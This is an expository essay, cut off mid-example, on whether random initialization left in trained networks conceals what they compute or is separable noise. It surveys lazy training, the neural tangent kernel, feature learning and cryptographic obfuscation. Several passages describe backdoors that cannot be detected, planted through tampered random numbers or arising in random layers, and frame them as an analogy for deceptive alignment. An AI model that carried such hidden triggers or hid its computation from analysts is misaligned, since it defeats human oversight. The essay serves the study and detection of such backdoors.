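# Leftover random initialization in trained neural networks: hidden structure or separable noise?

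## Random starting weights and the question they raise

A neural network is a computer program built from many small units called neurons. Each connection between two neurons has a weight, a number that gives the connection's strength. Training sets the weights automatically. Quanta Magazine (2023) gives the example of a network that sorts loan applications into "approve" and "deny". Training runs the network on a vast catalogue of examples and adjusts the weights until the network sorts them correctly. In the process, the network also becomes able to classify new applications.

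Training starts from random weights, because neurons that began with identical weights would receive identical corrections and never learn to do different jobs. This is called random initialization. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124,439,808 parameters, nearly all of them weights. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) describes initializing it by drawing the weights from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.02, then scaling some of them down further so that signals do not grow from layer to layer. According to *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026), 0.02 is also the default for the much newer Qwen 3.5.

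A computer generates a network's random-looking starting weights from one short number, the seed, using a fixed procedure. Anyone with the seed and the same software can regenerate those weights exactly. The choice of seed often makes little difference to how well the trained network performs. In *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026), five runs of a language model with 5.5 million parameters shared one data seed and differed only in the initialization seed. Their final perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, ranged from 13.79 to 13.90. However, the starting weights are at least a nuisance for anyone trying to interpret the weights of the trained network.

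Training moves the weights by gradient descent. A formula called the loss scores how badly the network does on the training examples, and the gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. Each step moves every weight a little in the opposite direction. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write down the rule which, with W for the weights, reads

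W(t+1) = W(t) − η ∇L(W(t)),

where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and η, the learning rate, a small positive number. Adding up all the steps gives

W = W0 + ΔW.

Here W is the trained weights, W0 is the starting weights, and ΔW is the learned part, the sum of every correction made during training. This split also holds for the more elaborate update rules used in practice, because ΔW is defined as W − W0. For example, a weight that began at 0.0131 and ended at 0.0127 has a learned part of −0.0004. If most weights in a network are like this one, the values in W are mostly left over from the random initialization.

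### A copy of the start, or its influence

Leftover randomness can mean two things, and it is easy to run them together.

One form of leftover initialization is a direct copy of the starting value within the final weight. For example, if a pixel is black, with value zero, in every training picture, the gradient for a weight connecting that pixel to a neuron is zero at every step, so plain gradient descent leaves the weight unchanged. Many training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so the copy fades as training goes on.

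The other is inherited influence, where the starting weights determine which of several end points training reaches, but their values don't remain in the final weights. Suppose a network had a single weight w and the loss (w² − 1)², which is zero at w = 1 and at w = −1. Gradient descent with small steps moves w to 1 if it starts at 0.1 or 0.2, and to −1 if it starts at −0.1. The final weight keeps only the sign of the starting weight. The same thing happens in a real network when the random seed determines which of a thousand interchangeable neurons comes to respond to which feature.

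The black-pixel weight is entirely a copy of its starting value, which had no effect on training. In the toy loss, the starting value influenced the outcome of training, but the final weight contains no copy of it. Finding a copy of the starting values in a trained network is therefore not evidence that they influenced training, or vice versa.

### Why the leftovers might hide something

Reading a program's code is usually a good way to find out how it works, but cryptographers study ways to prevent this. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it computes the same function while its code reveals as little as possible about how. Perfect obfuscation is impossible in general because, as *Endogenous Interpretation* (2026) recounts, Barak and colleagues constructed functions with a property that anyone can extract efficiently from any program computing them, but not from inputs and outputs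 alone. A weaker kind of obfuscation guarantees only that no efficient test can distinguish the obfuscated versions of two programs that compute the same function.

That weaker kind is enough to defeat an analyst. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that looks for mathematical explanations of what networks do, proved a result of this sort. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* summarises it. Under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can change a program's answer on one randomly chosen input and scramble the code so that a defender who has both the code and that input can do only negligibly better than chance at detecting the change.

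Constructions like this depend on pseudorandom numbers, which are not random but which no efficient test can tell from random ones. They look like the starting weights of a network. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues used this resemblance in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their construction, a dishonest trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The finished network has a secret weakness that no efficient test can find, even after the trainer publishes those numbers.

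Everyone agrees that a determined adversary can build such a network, but there is disagreement about whether ordinary training would produce one. ARC considers it "rather unlikely" that gradient descent would produce anything as precise as a cryptographic obfuscation, but much more plausible that it would produce networks that are scrambled in some looser sense. If it does, the millions of random numbers left over from initialization are one possible source of the scrambling.

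The hiding hypothesis is that the leftover randomness conceals what the network computes, as an obfuscator's randomness conceals how a program works. The rival noise hypothesis is that the randomness makes the weights look messy, but analysis can subtract it or average it away, leaving the structure that training put there.

The best theoretical support for hidden structure comes from Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They study networks whose first layer is a random matrix that compresses the input and that nobody has tampered with or trained. Under some conditions on the other layers and on the inputs, there are pairs of different inputs that such a network maps to almost the same output, even though nobody planted them. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find even one pair. They write that natural networks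 "inherently possess cryptographic properties". But these pairs are very unusual inputs, and an analyst could fail to find any of them and still understand well how the network handles ordinary ones.

The noise hypothesis relies on a kind of reasoning that mathematicians already use. They expect a tenth of the decimal digits of π to be zeros, though nobody has proved it, because the digits show no pattern and a patternless sequence would have that property. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes treating networks the same way, by assuming that their parts interact without structure until someone identifies some, and then revising the estimate. A strict proof can't make that assumption, so it has to bound every incidental interaction between parts, including those that have no effect.

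Some learned mechanisms are just hard to follow, so a failure to interpret a network is not always evidence of concealed randomness. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on small algorithmic tasks. These networks are already challenging to explain fully, even though one with eight parameters has very little room for concealed randomness.

### What "separable" could mean

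The noise hypothesis needs the randomness to be separable from the rest, and researchers use that idea in three ways.

*Subtraction* requires knowing the seed. Anyone who has it can regenerate W0 and subtract it from W to get ΔW exactly, but the result may not be very informative. In the toy loss above, the runs from 0.1 and 0.2 both end at w = 1, yet subtraction gives learned parts of 0.9 and 0.8. The final weight no longer depends on its starting value, so subtracting that value puts the noise back in. Even where a faithful copy of W0 does survive, ΔW alone doesn't determine what the network does. Signals pass through the sum W0 + ΔW and then through nonlinear operations, so the effect of a given correction depends on the random numbers it was added to. Goldwasser and colleagues show that having the starting numbers is also different from knowing that they were drawn honestly, and one remedy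 they discuss is for the client to supply the randomness.

*Recovery* means separating the random starting weights from the learned changes when an analyst has W but not the seed. The analyst can't tell from a single weight, such as 0.0127, how much of it came from the starting value and how much from training. A whole matrix provides more information, because a large table of independent random numbers has predictable overall properties, and a strong enough learned pattern will stand out against them. The separation is approximate, and a weak or diffuse pattern can go undetected.

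*Statistical description* leaves the randomness in place. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output, over random inputs, of a simple layered network with entirely random weights. They track summary statistics of the neurons' activity, such as means and correlations, from one layer to the next, without running any inputs through the network. The estimate is for that particular network, so the calculation uses its specific random weights.

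Some randomness is hard even to summarize, and ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how the estimator can handle it. Suppose a circuit takes 100 input bits but depends only on the first ten, and outputs 1 on 49% of the 1,024 possible settings of those ten. There is a reason why only ten bits matter, but the 49% is a fluke. A good explanation of the circuit would state which bits matter, and the estimator would find the 49% by checking the 1,024 cases.

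In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former ARC researcher doubted that one can always tell flukes from facts that need explaining, because the line between them was unclear and something dangerous could end up on the wrong side. In a 2026 reply, ARC gives up on drawing the line in advance. Random quantities get an empty explanation, structured ones get an explanation about as large as the network, and unstructured detail takes the estimator extra computing time. This proposal is cleaner than the one the researcher criticised, but we don't yet know whether it works for trained networks.

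### Every network, or a typical one

A worst-case claim covers every member of a class, including those designed to make it fail. An average-case claim covers members drawn at random and allows for rare failures. In arguments about hiding and noise, often one person is making a worst-case claim and the other an average-case claim.

One worst-case result concerns networks with just two layers of threshold units, which output 1 when their input passes a cutoff and 0 otherwise. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn to predict every such network from examples. The proof builds its hard examples from encrypted random messages, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that practical networks may still be learnable. The estimates of Wu and colleagues have an average-case guarantee. It covers the squared error averaged over random draws of the weights, so the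 method could still fail on an unlucky or deliberately altered set of weights.

"Average-case" hardness here means that the hidden input pairs Bogdanov and colleagues describe are hard to find for a typical random matrix. This is why their result is relevant to networks that nobody has tampered with.

A trained network fits neither description well. No adversary designed it, but it is far from a random draw, since training selected it from an enormous space of networks for its ability to do something. ARC's conjectures try to cover such cases by combining worst-case and average-case claims. *A computational no-coincidence principle* considers reversible circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits, and focuses on those in which no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. A random circuit would be expected to have about 2^n inputs that end in n zeros and give outputs that also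 do, so having none would be an extraordinary coincidence. The conjecture is that every circuit with none has a reasonably short explanation that an efficient checker accepts (the worst-case half), while for 99% of random circuits the checker accepts no explanation (the average-case half).

ARC conjectures that for any algorithm that trains a network, there is a companion algorithm that receives the same seed, runs for about as long, and produces an explanation good enough for accurate estimates on average over seeds. The seed here also includes the random choice of training data. If this is right, scrambling by the starting weights would do little to hinder an analyst who watched the training happen. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, an earlier piece on whether explanations can be learned alongside the network, ARC acknowledged that it had no strong argument for the worst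 case and no compelling counterexample.

### Lazy training and feature learning

The amount of initial randomness left in a trained network depends on the training regime. In the lazy regime, the weights barely move, and the network behaves throughout training like its linear approximation around the starting weights. In the feature-learning regime, which *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) also calls rich, the network's internal representations of its inputs change substantially to suit the task.

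*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) compares lazy and feature-learning networks in a small experiment. The networks had to learn XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, with part of the input range held out of training. The lazy networks represented the inputs by random, nearly perpendicular projections determined by the initialization. The feature-learning networks, which started from smaller weights, learned a compact representation that left out irrelevant inputs, and only they gave correct answers on the held-out part. Lazy training, which is also the regime with the simplest mathematics, thus leaves the most randomness in place, and the network computes with it.

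## Theory of training: how far weights move from their start

A network with one hidden layer is enough to show how training can change what a network does while hardly changing its weights. For an input x made of d numbers, the network computes

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x).

The sum runs over m hidden neurons, where m is the network's width. Neuron j has a vector w_j of incoming weights, one for each input number, and a single outgoing weight a_j. The function σ is a fixed nonlinearity, commonly ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose every weight starts as an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and every input vector has length 1.

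Each term a_j σ(w_j·x) then has a size of about 1 and a random sign, so the terms mostly cancel and their sum has a size of about √m. Dividing by √m gives a starting output of size about 1.

### Why small changes are enough

Suppose training has to raise the output on one input x by 1. The gradient of f is (1/√m) a_j σ′(w_j·x) x with respect to w_j, where σ′ is the slope of σ, and (1/√m) σ(w_j·x) with respect to a_j. Both have a size of about 1/√m. Gradient descent moves every weight in proportion to its gradient, and a movement of about 1/√m per neuron is enough. Each neuron then changes the output by its gradient times its movement, or about 1/√m × 1/√m = 1/m. Gradient descent moves every weight in the direction that raises the output, so all m changes have the same sign and add up to about 1. Random movements of the same size would mostly cancel and shift the output by only about 1/√m.

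With m = 10,000 and d = 100, the incoming weights form a matrix with a million entries, each about 1 in size. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is about 1,000 at the start. Training moves each of the 10,000 rows by about 0.01, so ΔW has a norm of about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. A typical weight changes by a thousandth of its starting size, but the output changes by as much as its starting value.

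Such small movements make the network almost linear in its weights. Writing f0 for the network at its starting weights, and letting ΔW include the changes in the outgoing weights too,

f(x) ≈ f0(x) + ∇f0(x)·ΔW.

The error comes from the curvature of σ. For a smooth σ, each neuron contributes an error of about (1/√m) × (1/√m)², and m such errors add up to at most about 1/√m, or 0.01 here. The approximation is linear in the weights, but it can still be very nonlinear as a function of x.

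Training uses many examples, so it also matters how a step on one example affects the output on another. In the linear approximation, a step that raises the output on x′ changes the output on x in proportion to

K(x, x′) = ∇f0(x)·∇f0(x′) = (1/m) Σ_j [a_j² σ′(w_j·x) σ′(w_j·x′) (x·x′) + σ(w_j·x) σ(w_j·x′)].

This is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). They proved that, for networks of any depth, as the width grows, the kernel at the start of training converges to a fixed function and then stays constant during training. This function depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting weights. In the two-layer case, the kernel converges by the law of large numbers, since K is an average over m independent neurons, and it stays constant because the weights move only slightly.

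For ReLU the fixed function has a simple form. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, the paper that gave lazy training its name, write it in terms of the angle φ between the two inputs. With the weights and inputs used here it becomes

K = [2(π − φ) cos φ + sin φ] / 2π.

The kernel is 1 for identical inputs, about 0.16 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones. Its formula contains no weights, so two very wide networks with different seeds have nearly the same kernel even though they share no weights.

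### The learned part as a sum over training examples

With squared loss, each small step of training changes the weights by −η Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) ∇f0(x_i), where y_i is the target for example x_i. In the lazy limit the gradients ∇f0(x_i) stay fixed, so all the steps add up to

ΔW = Σ_i c_i ∇f0(x_i).

The coefficient c_i is the sum of η(y_i − f(x_i)) over training. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) solve for these coefficients in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If training runs to convergence, the coefficients are K⁻¹(y − f0), where K is the matrix of kernel values for every pair of training examples, y is the vector of targets, and f0 is the vector of starting outputs.

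With 500 training examples, 500 coefficients therefore describe the changes to all 1,010,000 weights of the example network, for anyone who has the seed and the data. That person could find the coefficients by solving 500 linear equations. Rerunning the training program from the same seed would reproduce any network, lazy or not, but lazy training also gives a formula for the final weights.

The learned change in the weights, ΔW, still depends heavily on the random initialization. In the ReLU network, the change in neuron j's incoming weights is a_j/√m times the sum of c_i x_i over the training examples on which that neuron was active at the start. The factor a_j is random, and the sum covers a random subset of roughly half the data. Subtracting W0 removes a matrix a thousand times larger than ΔW, but ΔW is still hard to interpret without the random numbers that shaped it.

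The function is easier to read than the weights. Substituting the formula for ΔW into the linear approximation gives

f(x) = f0(x) + Σ_i c_i K(x, x_i).

Every prediction of a lazy network is its starting output plus a sum over training examples, each weighted by its similarity to the input x, as measured by the kernel K. An analyst can therefore see which examples raised or lowered the prediction, and by how much. The seed affects the prediction through small fluctuations in K and through the starting function f0. Lee and colleagues show that training cancels f0 on the training inputs but leaves some of it on all other inputs. This remainder averages to zero across seeds, so averaging the predictions of many networks removes it, as does subtracting f0 from the output before training starts. For lazy networks, this theory comes close to proving that leftover initialization is separable noise.

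However, the formula has limits as an explanation. Because of the K⁻¹, each coefficient depends on all the other examples, and a list of coefficients doesn't give the rule the network learned. For a network trained on XOR, the list would show which inputs resemble each other, but a reader would still have to work out that the rule is "exactly one". The list also grows with the data. A language model usually trains on more tokens (words or pieces of words) than it has weights, so a list with an entry for every training prediction would be longer than the list of weights. The formula gives the output on any chosen input, but finding an input with a harmful output still requires a search.

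There are technical limits too. A network with ten outputs needs ten coefficients per example. Adam, an optimizer used to train many large models, rescales each weight's step separately, so its steps are not plain sums of gradients. An analyst without the seed could use the limiting kernel instead of the true one, but inverting K can magnify small errors. Chizat and colleagues found a kernel prone to this in VGG-11, an image classifier. The largest 0.2% of the kernel's eigenvalues were about ten times larger than the rest.

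### Laziness as a matter of output scale

Chizat and colleagues argued that the scale of the output causes lazy training, even though the derivation makes width look like the cause. If the output of a smooth model h(w) starts at zero and is multiplied by a large number α, training only has to change h by 1/α to change the scaled output by 1. A small movement of the weights is enough, and over a small enough movement any smooth function is approximately linear.

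A model with a single weight shows how scaling up the output reduces weight movement. Let the output be α(w² − 1), with w starting at 1 and a target output of 1. When α = 1, the weight must reach √2 ≈ 1.414, while the linear approximation at the start gives 1.5. When α = 100, the weight must reach 1.00499, and the linear approximation gives 1.005. The larger α reduces the weight's movement by a factor of about 80 and the gap between the exact and linear answers by a factor of nearly 7,000. Chizat and colleagues proved that, in general, over a fixed training time the movement shrinks like 1/α and the gap like 1/α².

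Their test for laziness compares the distance the output has to travel with the curvature of the model. For squared loss and a target y*, training is lazy when

κ = ‖h(w0) − y*‖ × ‖D²h(w0)‖ / ‖Dh(w0)‖²

is much smaller than 1, where Dh and D²h are the first and second derivatives of the model with respect to its weights. In the one-weight example κ is 1/(2α).

The factor 1/√m in the two-layer network counts as a large output scale by this measure. With a factor of 1/m, κ would not shrink as the network grew, and wide networks would not become lazy. Li, Luo and Zhou (2024), in *Demystifying Lazy Training of Neural Networks from a Macroscopic Viewpoint*, showed that 1/√m is not essential in deep networks either. Gradient descent there is lazy whenever the scale of the starting output, as they measure it, grows like any positive power of the width.

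In 2018 and 2019, researchers disagreed about whether ordinary networks train this way. Lee and colleagues found that the linear approximation closely followed the training of several networks of practical size, including a wide residual network for images. In one experiment comparing lazy and ordinary training, Chizat and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 50 neurons on the outputs of a three-neuron network, using inputs with 100 dimensions. The larger the starting weights, the lazier the training became and the worse the network did on new inputs. In small two-dimensional versions, ordinary training turned the neurons towards the three correct directions, while lazy training fitted the data without finding them.

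They also trained widened versions of two image classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They multiplied the output by ten million to force lazy training.

| Network | Training | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | ordinary | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11 | lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet | ordinary | 99.4% | 91.0% |
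| ResNet | lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The large gap overstates what a network loses by not learning features. The lazy networks could not fit even their training images, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to the badly behaved kernel. They also cite a linearized network with a specially designed architecture that reached 77.4% accuracy, and a method using fixed random features that reached 84.2%. The experiments do show that these image classifiers are far from lazy when trained in the usual way.

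The same question bears on the lottery ticket hypothesis, roughly the idea that a random network already contains a small subnetwork that does the task well. In *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, John Wentworth proposed that the "tickets" are instead the functions that the linear approximation around the starting weights can express, and that training picks out those that fit the data. The main objection, raised in the comments on his post, is that individual neurons in such a model compute the same functions throughout training, so the model can't explain how networks learn features.

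A version of the sum over examples still holds outside the lazy regime. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020), Pedro Domingos proved that the output of any differentiable model trained by gradient flow is its starting output plus a sum over training examples, with similarities added up along the path of training. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended this to the optimizers people use in practice, including Adam. Their version gives the expected output of a smooth network, with an error proportional to the learning rate.

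These formulas are much less useful to an analyst than the lazy one. Computing them requires the gradients at every moment of training, whereas the lazy formula needs only the starting weights and one number per training example. The coefficient on each training example also depends on the input the analyst is studying, rather than being the same for every input as in the lazy regime.

### Feature learning in very wide networks

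If the two-layer network's output is scaled by 1/m instead of 1/√m, and the learning rate is raised by a factor of m to compensate, the weights move much farther from their start. A change of 1 in a neuron's response now changes the output by only 1/m, so changing the output by 1 requires every neuron's response to change by about 1. With m = 10,000 and d = 100, ΔW has a norm of about 100 instead of 1. After training, the neurons respond to different features of the input than they did at the start.

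Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, studied all recipes that set the size of each layer's weights and the learning rate as powers of the width. They excluded recipes under which the network blows up or its function never changes, and proved that every other recipe leads, as the width grows, to either the kernel behaviour described above or feature learning, but never both. The theorem covers two nonlinearities, tanh and a smooth version of ReLU, and assumes that training time stays fixed while the width grows.

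The default recipe puts very wide networks in the lazy regime. The learning rate must shrink in proportion to 1/width to keep the outputs from blowing up, and at that rate the features stop changing. Yang and Hu's alternative, the maximal-update parametrization (µP), changes the scalings so that every layer changes the features as much as possible without a blow-up. For one hidden layer, µP is equivalent to the 1/m recipe.

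In the feature-learning limit, the function the network computes no longer depends on the seed. A network with σ removed shows how this can happen. Let f(x) = (1/m) Σ_j v_j u_j x, with a single input x = 1 and a target of 1. The starting output is close to 0 because the products v_j u_j have random signs. One training step of suitable size adds half of v_j to each u_j and half of u_j to each v_j. The output is then the average of (v_j + u_j/2)(u_j + v_j/2) over all neurons. The average of v_j u_j is about 0, while u_j² and v_j² both average about 1, so the output is about ½ + ½ = 1. With 10,000 neurons, it differs from 1 by only about 0.01, whatever the seed.

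Every weight in this network still contains its own random starting value and half of another starting value, yet an analyst can predict the output without knowing any of these values. Yang and Hu make the same kind of prediction for nonlinear networks. They track the probability distribution of the neurons' weights and activities at each training step, and the trained network behaves like a large random sample from the final distribution. This is a statistical description of the trained network, in the sense used earlier.

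Lazy networks, by contrast, retain traces of f0 in their predictions. Their weights stay closer to the start than those of feature-learning networks, yet their function depends more on the seed. The five *Three-Phase Transformer* runs reached similar perplexities, which is consistent with feature learning, though networks can perform equally well without computing the same function.

Yang and Hu's result covers any input chosen before the weights are drawn. In a finite network, an input chosen afterwards to suit a particular set of weights can still be an exception. The hidden input pairs that Bogdanov and colleagues describe depend on the particular random matrix, so they can exist even where typical inputs show no trace of the seed.

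### Entries and spectral norms

In µP, the first layer's incoming weights move substantially because the number of inputs stays fixed as the network grows. But most of a deep network's weights are in matrices that connect one wide layer to another. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, showed that a network can learn new features by changing these matrices while nearly every entry stays close to its starting value.

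In a matrix W that connects n neurons to n others, the entries of the initial matrix W0 are about 1/√n in size, and under µP the entries of the change during training, ΔW, are about 1/n. For n = 10,000 these are 0.01 and 0.0001, so a typical weight changes by about 1%. If the input activities are each about 1 in size, a neuron in the next layer receives 10,000 terms of size 0.01 from W0. Their signs are random, so they add up to about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. The neuron also receives 10,000 terms of size 0.0001 from ΔW. Training has aligned ΔW with the activities, so these terms have the same sign and add up to about 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1.

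They line up because gradient descent builds ΔW from outer products. The step for one example is a matrix whose entry in row j and column k is a number for neuron j times the activity of neuron k. When similar activities come in later, the terms in each row add up instead of cancelling. The spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch any vector, measures this kind of effect. The table below uses the scalings of Yang and colleagues to give rough sizes for n = 10,000, with unknown constant factors set to 1.

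| Quantity | Starting weights W0 | ΔW with feature learning | ΔW in the lazy regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical entry | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Frobenius norm | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Spectral norm | 2 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Contribution to a neuron's input | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Without weight decay, most individual weights stay near their starting values in both regimes. In the feature-learning matrix, the squared entries of the learned part add up to one ten-thousandth of those of the starting part, yet the learned part contributes about as much to what the next layer receives. A trained network's closeness to its initialization therefore does not show that it is lazy. To find out, an observer would have to compare the spectral norms or check whether the network's features have changed.

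Yang and colleagues tested this with networks of widths from 16 to 4,096, trained to tell aeroplanes from cars in 200 CIFAR-10 images. Under µP, the relative changes in the features and in the spectral norm of the weights stayed roughly constant as the networks grew. Under the scaling that Jacot and colleagues used, both fell like 1/√n. The relative change in the Frobenius norm fell with width even under µP, so anyone tracking only that norm would have wrongly concluded that the wide networks were becoming lazy.

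The calculation assumes that ΔW is concentrated in a few directions. This is exactly true for one step on one example. In networks of width 300, Yang and colleagues found that the effective number of directions in a single step stayed below 10 even for large batches of images. But a long training run on varied data adds up many different steps. If ΔW came to fill a large share of the available directions at the same spectral norm, its entries would approach the size of the initial weights. The claim that individual weights stay near their start is therefore much safer for short training runs than for long ones.

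This is mixed evidence for the hiding hypothesis. Someone who reads a feature-learning matrix entry by entry will see almost only noise, even though about half of what the matrix does is learned. But a learned part with few directions and a large spectral norm is also the kind an analyst has the best chance of recovering without the seed.

### Networks that change regime

Yang and Hu's theorem classifies networks by their training recipe, for a fixed length of training. A single network can also pass from one regime to the other if it trains for long enough. In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) analysed a two-layer network with the 1/m scaling. Its inputs are high-dimensional random vectors, and the target depends on only one direction in the input space, plus noise.

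They found that training goes through three stages. At first the network finds the relevant direction, and its errors on training data and new data fall together. How long this takes does not depend on the network's width. In a long middle stage, the training error falls slowly while the error on new data stays about the same. Once training time is comparable to the width m, the network starts to fit the noise in the targets. The outgoing weights grow, the error on new data rises, and the network loses the direction it had found. It ends up with the same error on new data as a kernel method whose kernel does not depend on the data.

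This network learns features first and ends up performing like a lazy one. The last stage starts later in wider networks, so it is easier to stop training them before it begins. Montanari and Urbani derived the stages with methods from statistical physics, using an approximation for the network's errors, and rigorously proved only some of the results. The last stage depends on training repeatedly on the same noisy examples, and they note that a network trained on each example only once does not overfit in this way.

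A network can also leave the lazy regime during training. Yang and Hu mention an earlier toy model in which a large learning rate causes this after a time that grows with the logarithm of the width. In small experiments, Guo and colleagues tracked the kernel during training and found that inputs of the same class gradually became more similar to each other under it, which can't happen in the lazy limit.

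The evidence for large language models is less direct. Yang and Hu's argument concerns pretraining, in which a model such as the 2018 language model BERT learns from a lot of general text before being adapted to a particular task. In the kernel limit, the features after pretraining are the same as those of the random network. Yang and Hu proved that pretraining in this limit gives no advantage over a random start when the final layer is replaced for a new task, even if the whole network is then trained further. To illustrate this, they trained word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. The kernel version placed American cities and states essentially at random, while the feature-learning version separated the two groups.

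Pretraining helps real language models, so they can't be close to the kernel limit. This inference is based on the models' behavior, not on measurements of their kernels, and it does not establish how far each layer's features have moved.

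## Theory from cryptography: how obfuscation uses randomness

In a wide feature-learning network, nearly every weight can look like noise even when the learned part accounts for half of what the network computes. Cryptographers deliberately build similar programs, in which almost every number looks random but the code computes a fixed function. How similar the two cases are depends on what the random numbers do in each.

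### What an obfuscator promises

An obfuscator O takes a program C, written as a circuit of simple logic gates, and returns a program O(C) that gives the same output on every input. The strongest definition of security is virtual black-box obfuscation, under which having the code is no more useful than having a sealed box that runs it. Formally, for every efficient adversary A, which reads the code and outputs 0 or 1, there must be an efficient simulator S such that

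|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C = 1]| is negligible.

The superscript means that S can submit inputs to C and see the outputs, but not C's code. "Negligible" means shrinking faster than 1 over any polynomial in the security parameter λ, a number that sets how hard the scheme should be to break.

Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that this perfect obfuscation is impossible in general. Their argument uses two secret random strings, α and β. Program C outputs β when its input is α and outputs 0 otherwise. Program D takes another program as input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β. Anyone with the code of both can run D on C and get 1, however thoroughly the obfuscator has scrambled them. Someone who can only run the two programs as sealed boxes has no code to feed to D, and would have to guess α to tell C from a program that always outputs 0. If the strings are 128 bits long, each guess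 succeeds with probability 2^−128.

A switch that selects C or D combines the pair into a single program. Circuits have a fixed input size, so D can't take a circuit as large as itself, and the full proof avoids this limit by using encryption that allows computation on encrypted data. The theorem rules out a universal obfuscator, but its counterexamples are programs that receive their own code as input, and an ordinary network never receives its own weights as input.

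Indistinguishability obfuscation is the weaker kind introduced earlier. It applies to any two circuits C0 and C1 that have the same size and agree on every input, and requires that for every efficient adversary A

|Pr[A(iO(C0)) = 1] − Pr[A(iO(C1)) = 1]| is negligible.

This definition doesn't require the code to be hard to understand. With unlimited time, an obfuscator could meet it by publishing the smallest circuit that computes the function, using a fixed rule to break ties. Equivalent programs would then produce identical code. That circuit might also be the clearest possible description of the function.

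That slow obfuscator uses no randomness, but a fast one needs it. If a fast obfuscator used no randomness, an adversary could tell apart any two equivalent programs that it turned into different code. To be secure, it would have to turn all equivalent programs into the same code, and comparing its outputs would then be a fast test of whether two circuits are equivalent. Computer scientists believe no such test exists. A fast obfuscator therefore leaves some differences between equivalent programs in the code and hides them with random numbers.

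If one program computes the function without exposing a particular secret, then obfuscating any other version of the same size won't expose the secret either. Otherwise, an efficient test could tell the two obfuscated programs apart, which the guarantee rules out.

### Building one

For almost twenty years, every proposed construction depended on assumptions that its inventors had made up for the purpose, and other cryptographers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction from problems that cryptographers had long studied for other reasons. It needs four assumptions:

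- In certain pairs of algebraic groups linked by an operation called a pairing, an efficient test can't tell particular related elements from unrelated random ones.
- Systems of linear equations in modular arithmetic look random once every equation contains a small error. This is learning with errors (LWE).
- Such systems also look random when only a few of the equations contain errors, which may be large. This is learning parity with noise (LPN).
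- Some pseudorandom generator stretches n random bits to n^(1+τ) bits, for some τ above 0, although each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits.

All four assumptions must hold even against attackers whose running time grows almost exponentially. The pairing assumption has the least certain future. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some widely used cryptography. They have not published the details, so outsiders can't tell whether pairings are affected.

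Nobody runs this construction in practice. According to *Obfuscation* (2026), a technical introduction to the field, schemes of this kind have running times above λ^10, where λ is the security parameter. With λ = 100, that is more than 10^20 steps. The smallest GPT-2 uses roughly 250 million arithmetic operations to process one token, so a network of that size is too small to contain a program obfuscated with any known provably secure scheme.

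For decades programmers have shuffled the logic of compiled software to protect it from being copied or modified. This takes less computation than provably secure obfuscation, but others have regularly undone it. That is some evidence for the noise hypothesis, since anything gradient descent scrambled by accident would presumably be closer to the shuffled software than to a provably secure scheme. The evidence is limited, though, because people who break such software usually know roughly what it was written to do, and they study one program at a time.

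### Masking a product of matrices

Kilian's randomization is one of the simplest ways to cover a program with random numbers. Suppose that a program multiplies two matrices, M1 and M2, and that its owner wants to publish it without revealing either. The owner draws a random invertible matrix R, keeps it secret, and publishes M1R and R⁻¹M2. Anyone who multiplies the two published matrices gets

(M1R)(R⁻¹M2) = M1M2,

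because R and R⁻¹ cancel.

A small example uses arithmetic modulo 5, which keeps only the remainder after division by 5, so that 3 + 4 = 2 and 2 × 3 = 1. With a semicolon between the rows of a matrix, let

M1 = [1 1; 0 1] and M2 = [1 0; 1 1], so M1M2 = [2 1; 1 1].

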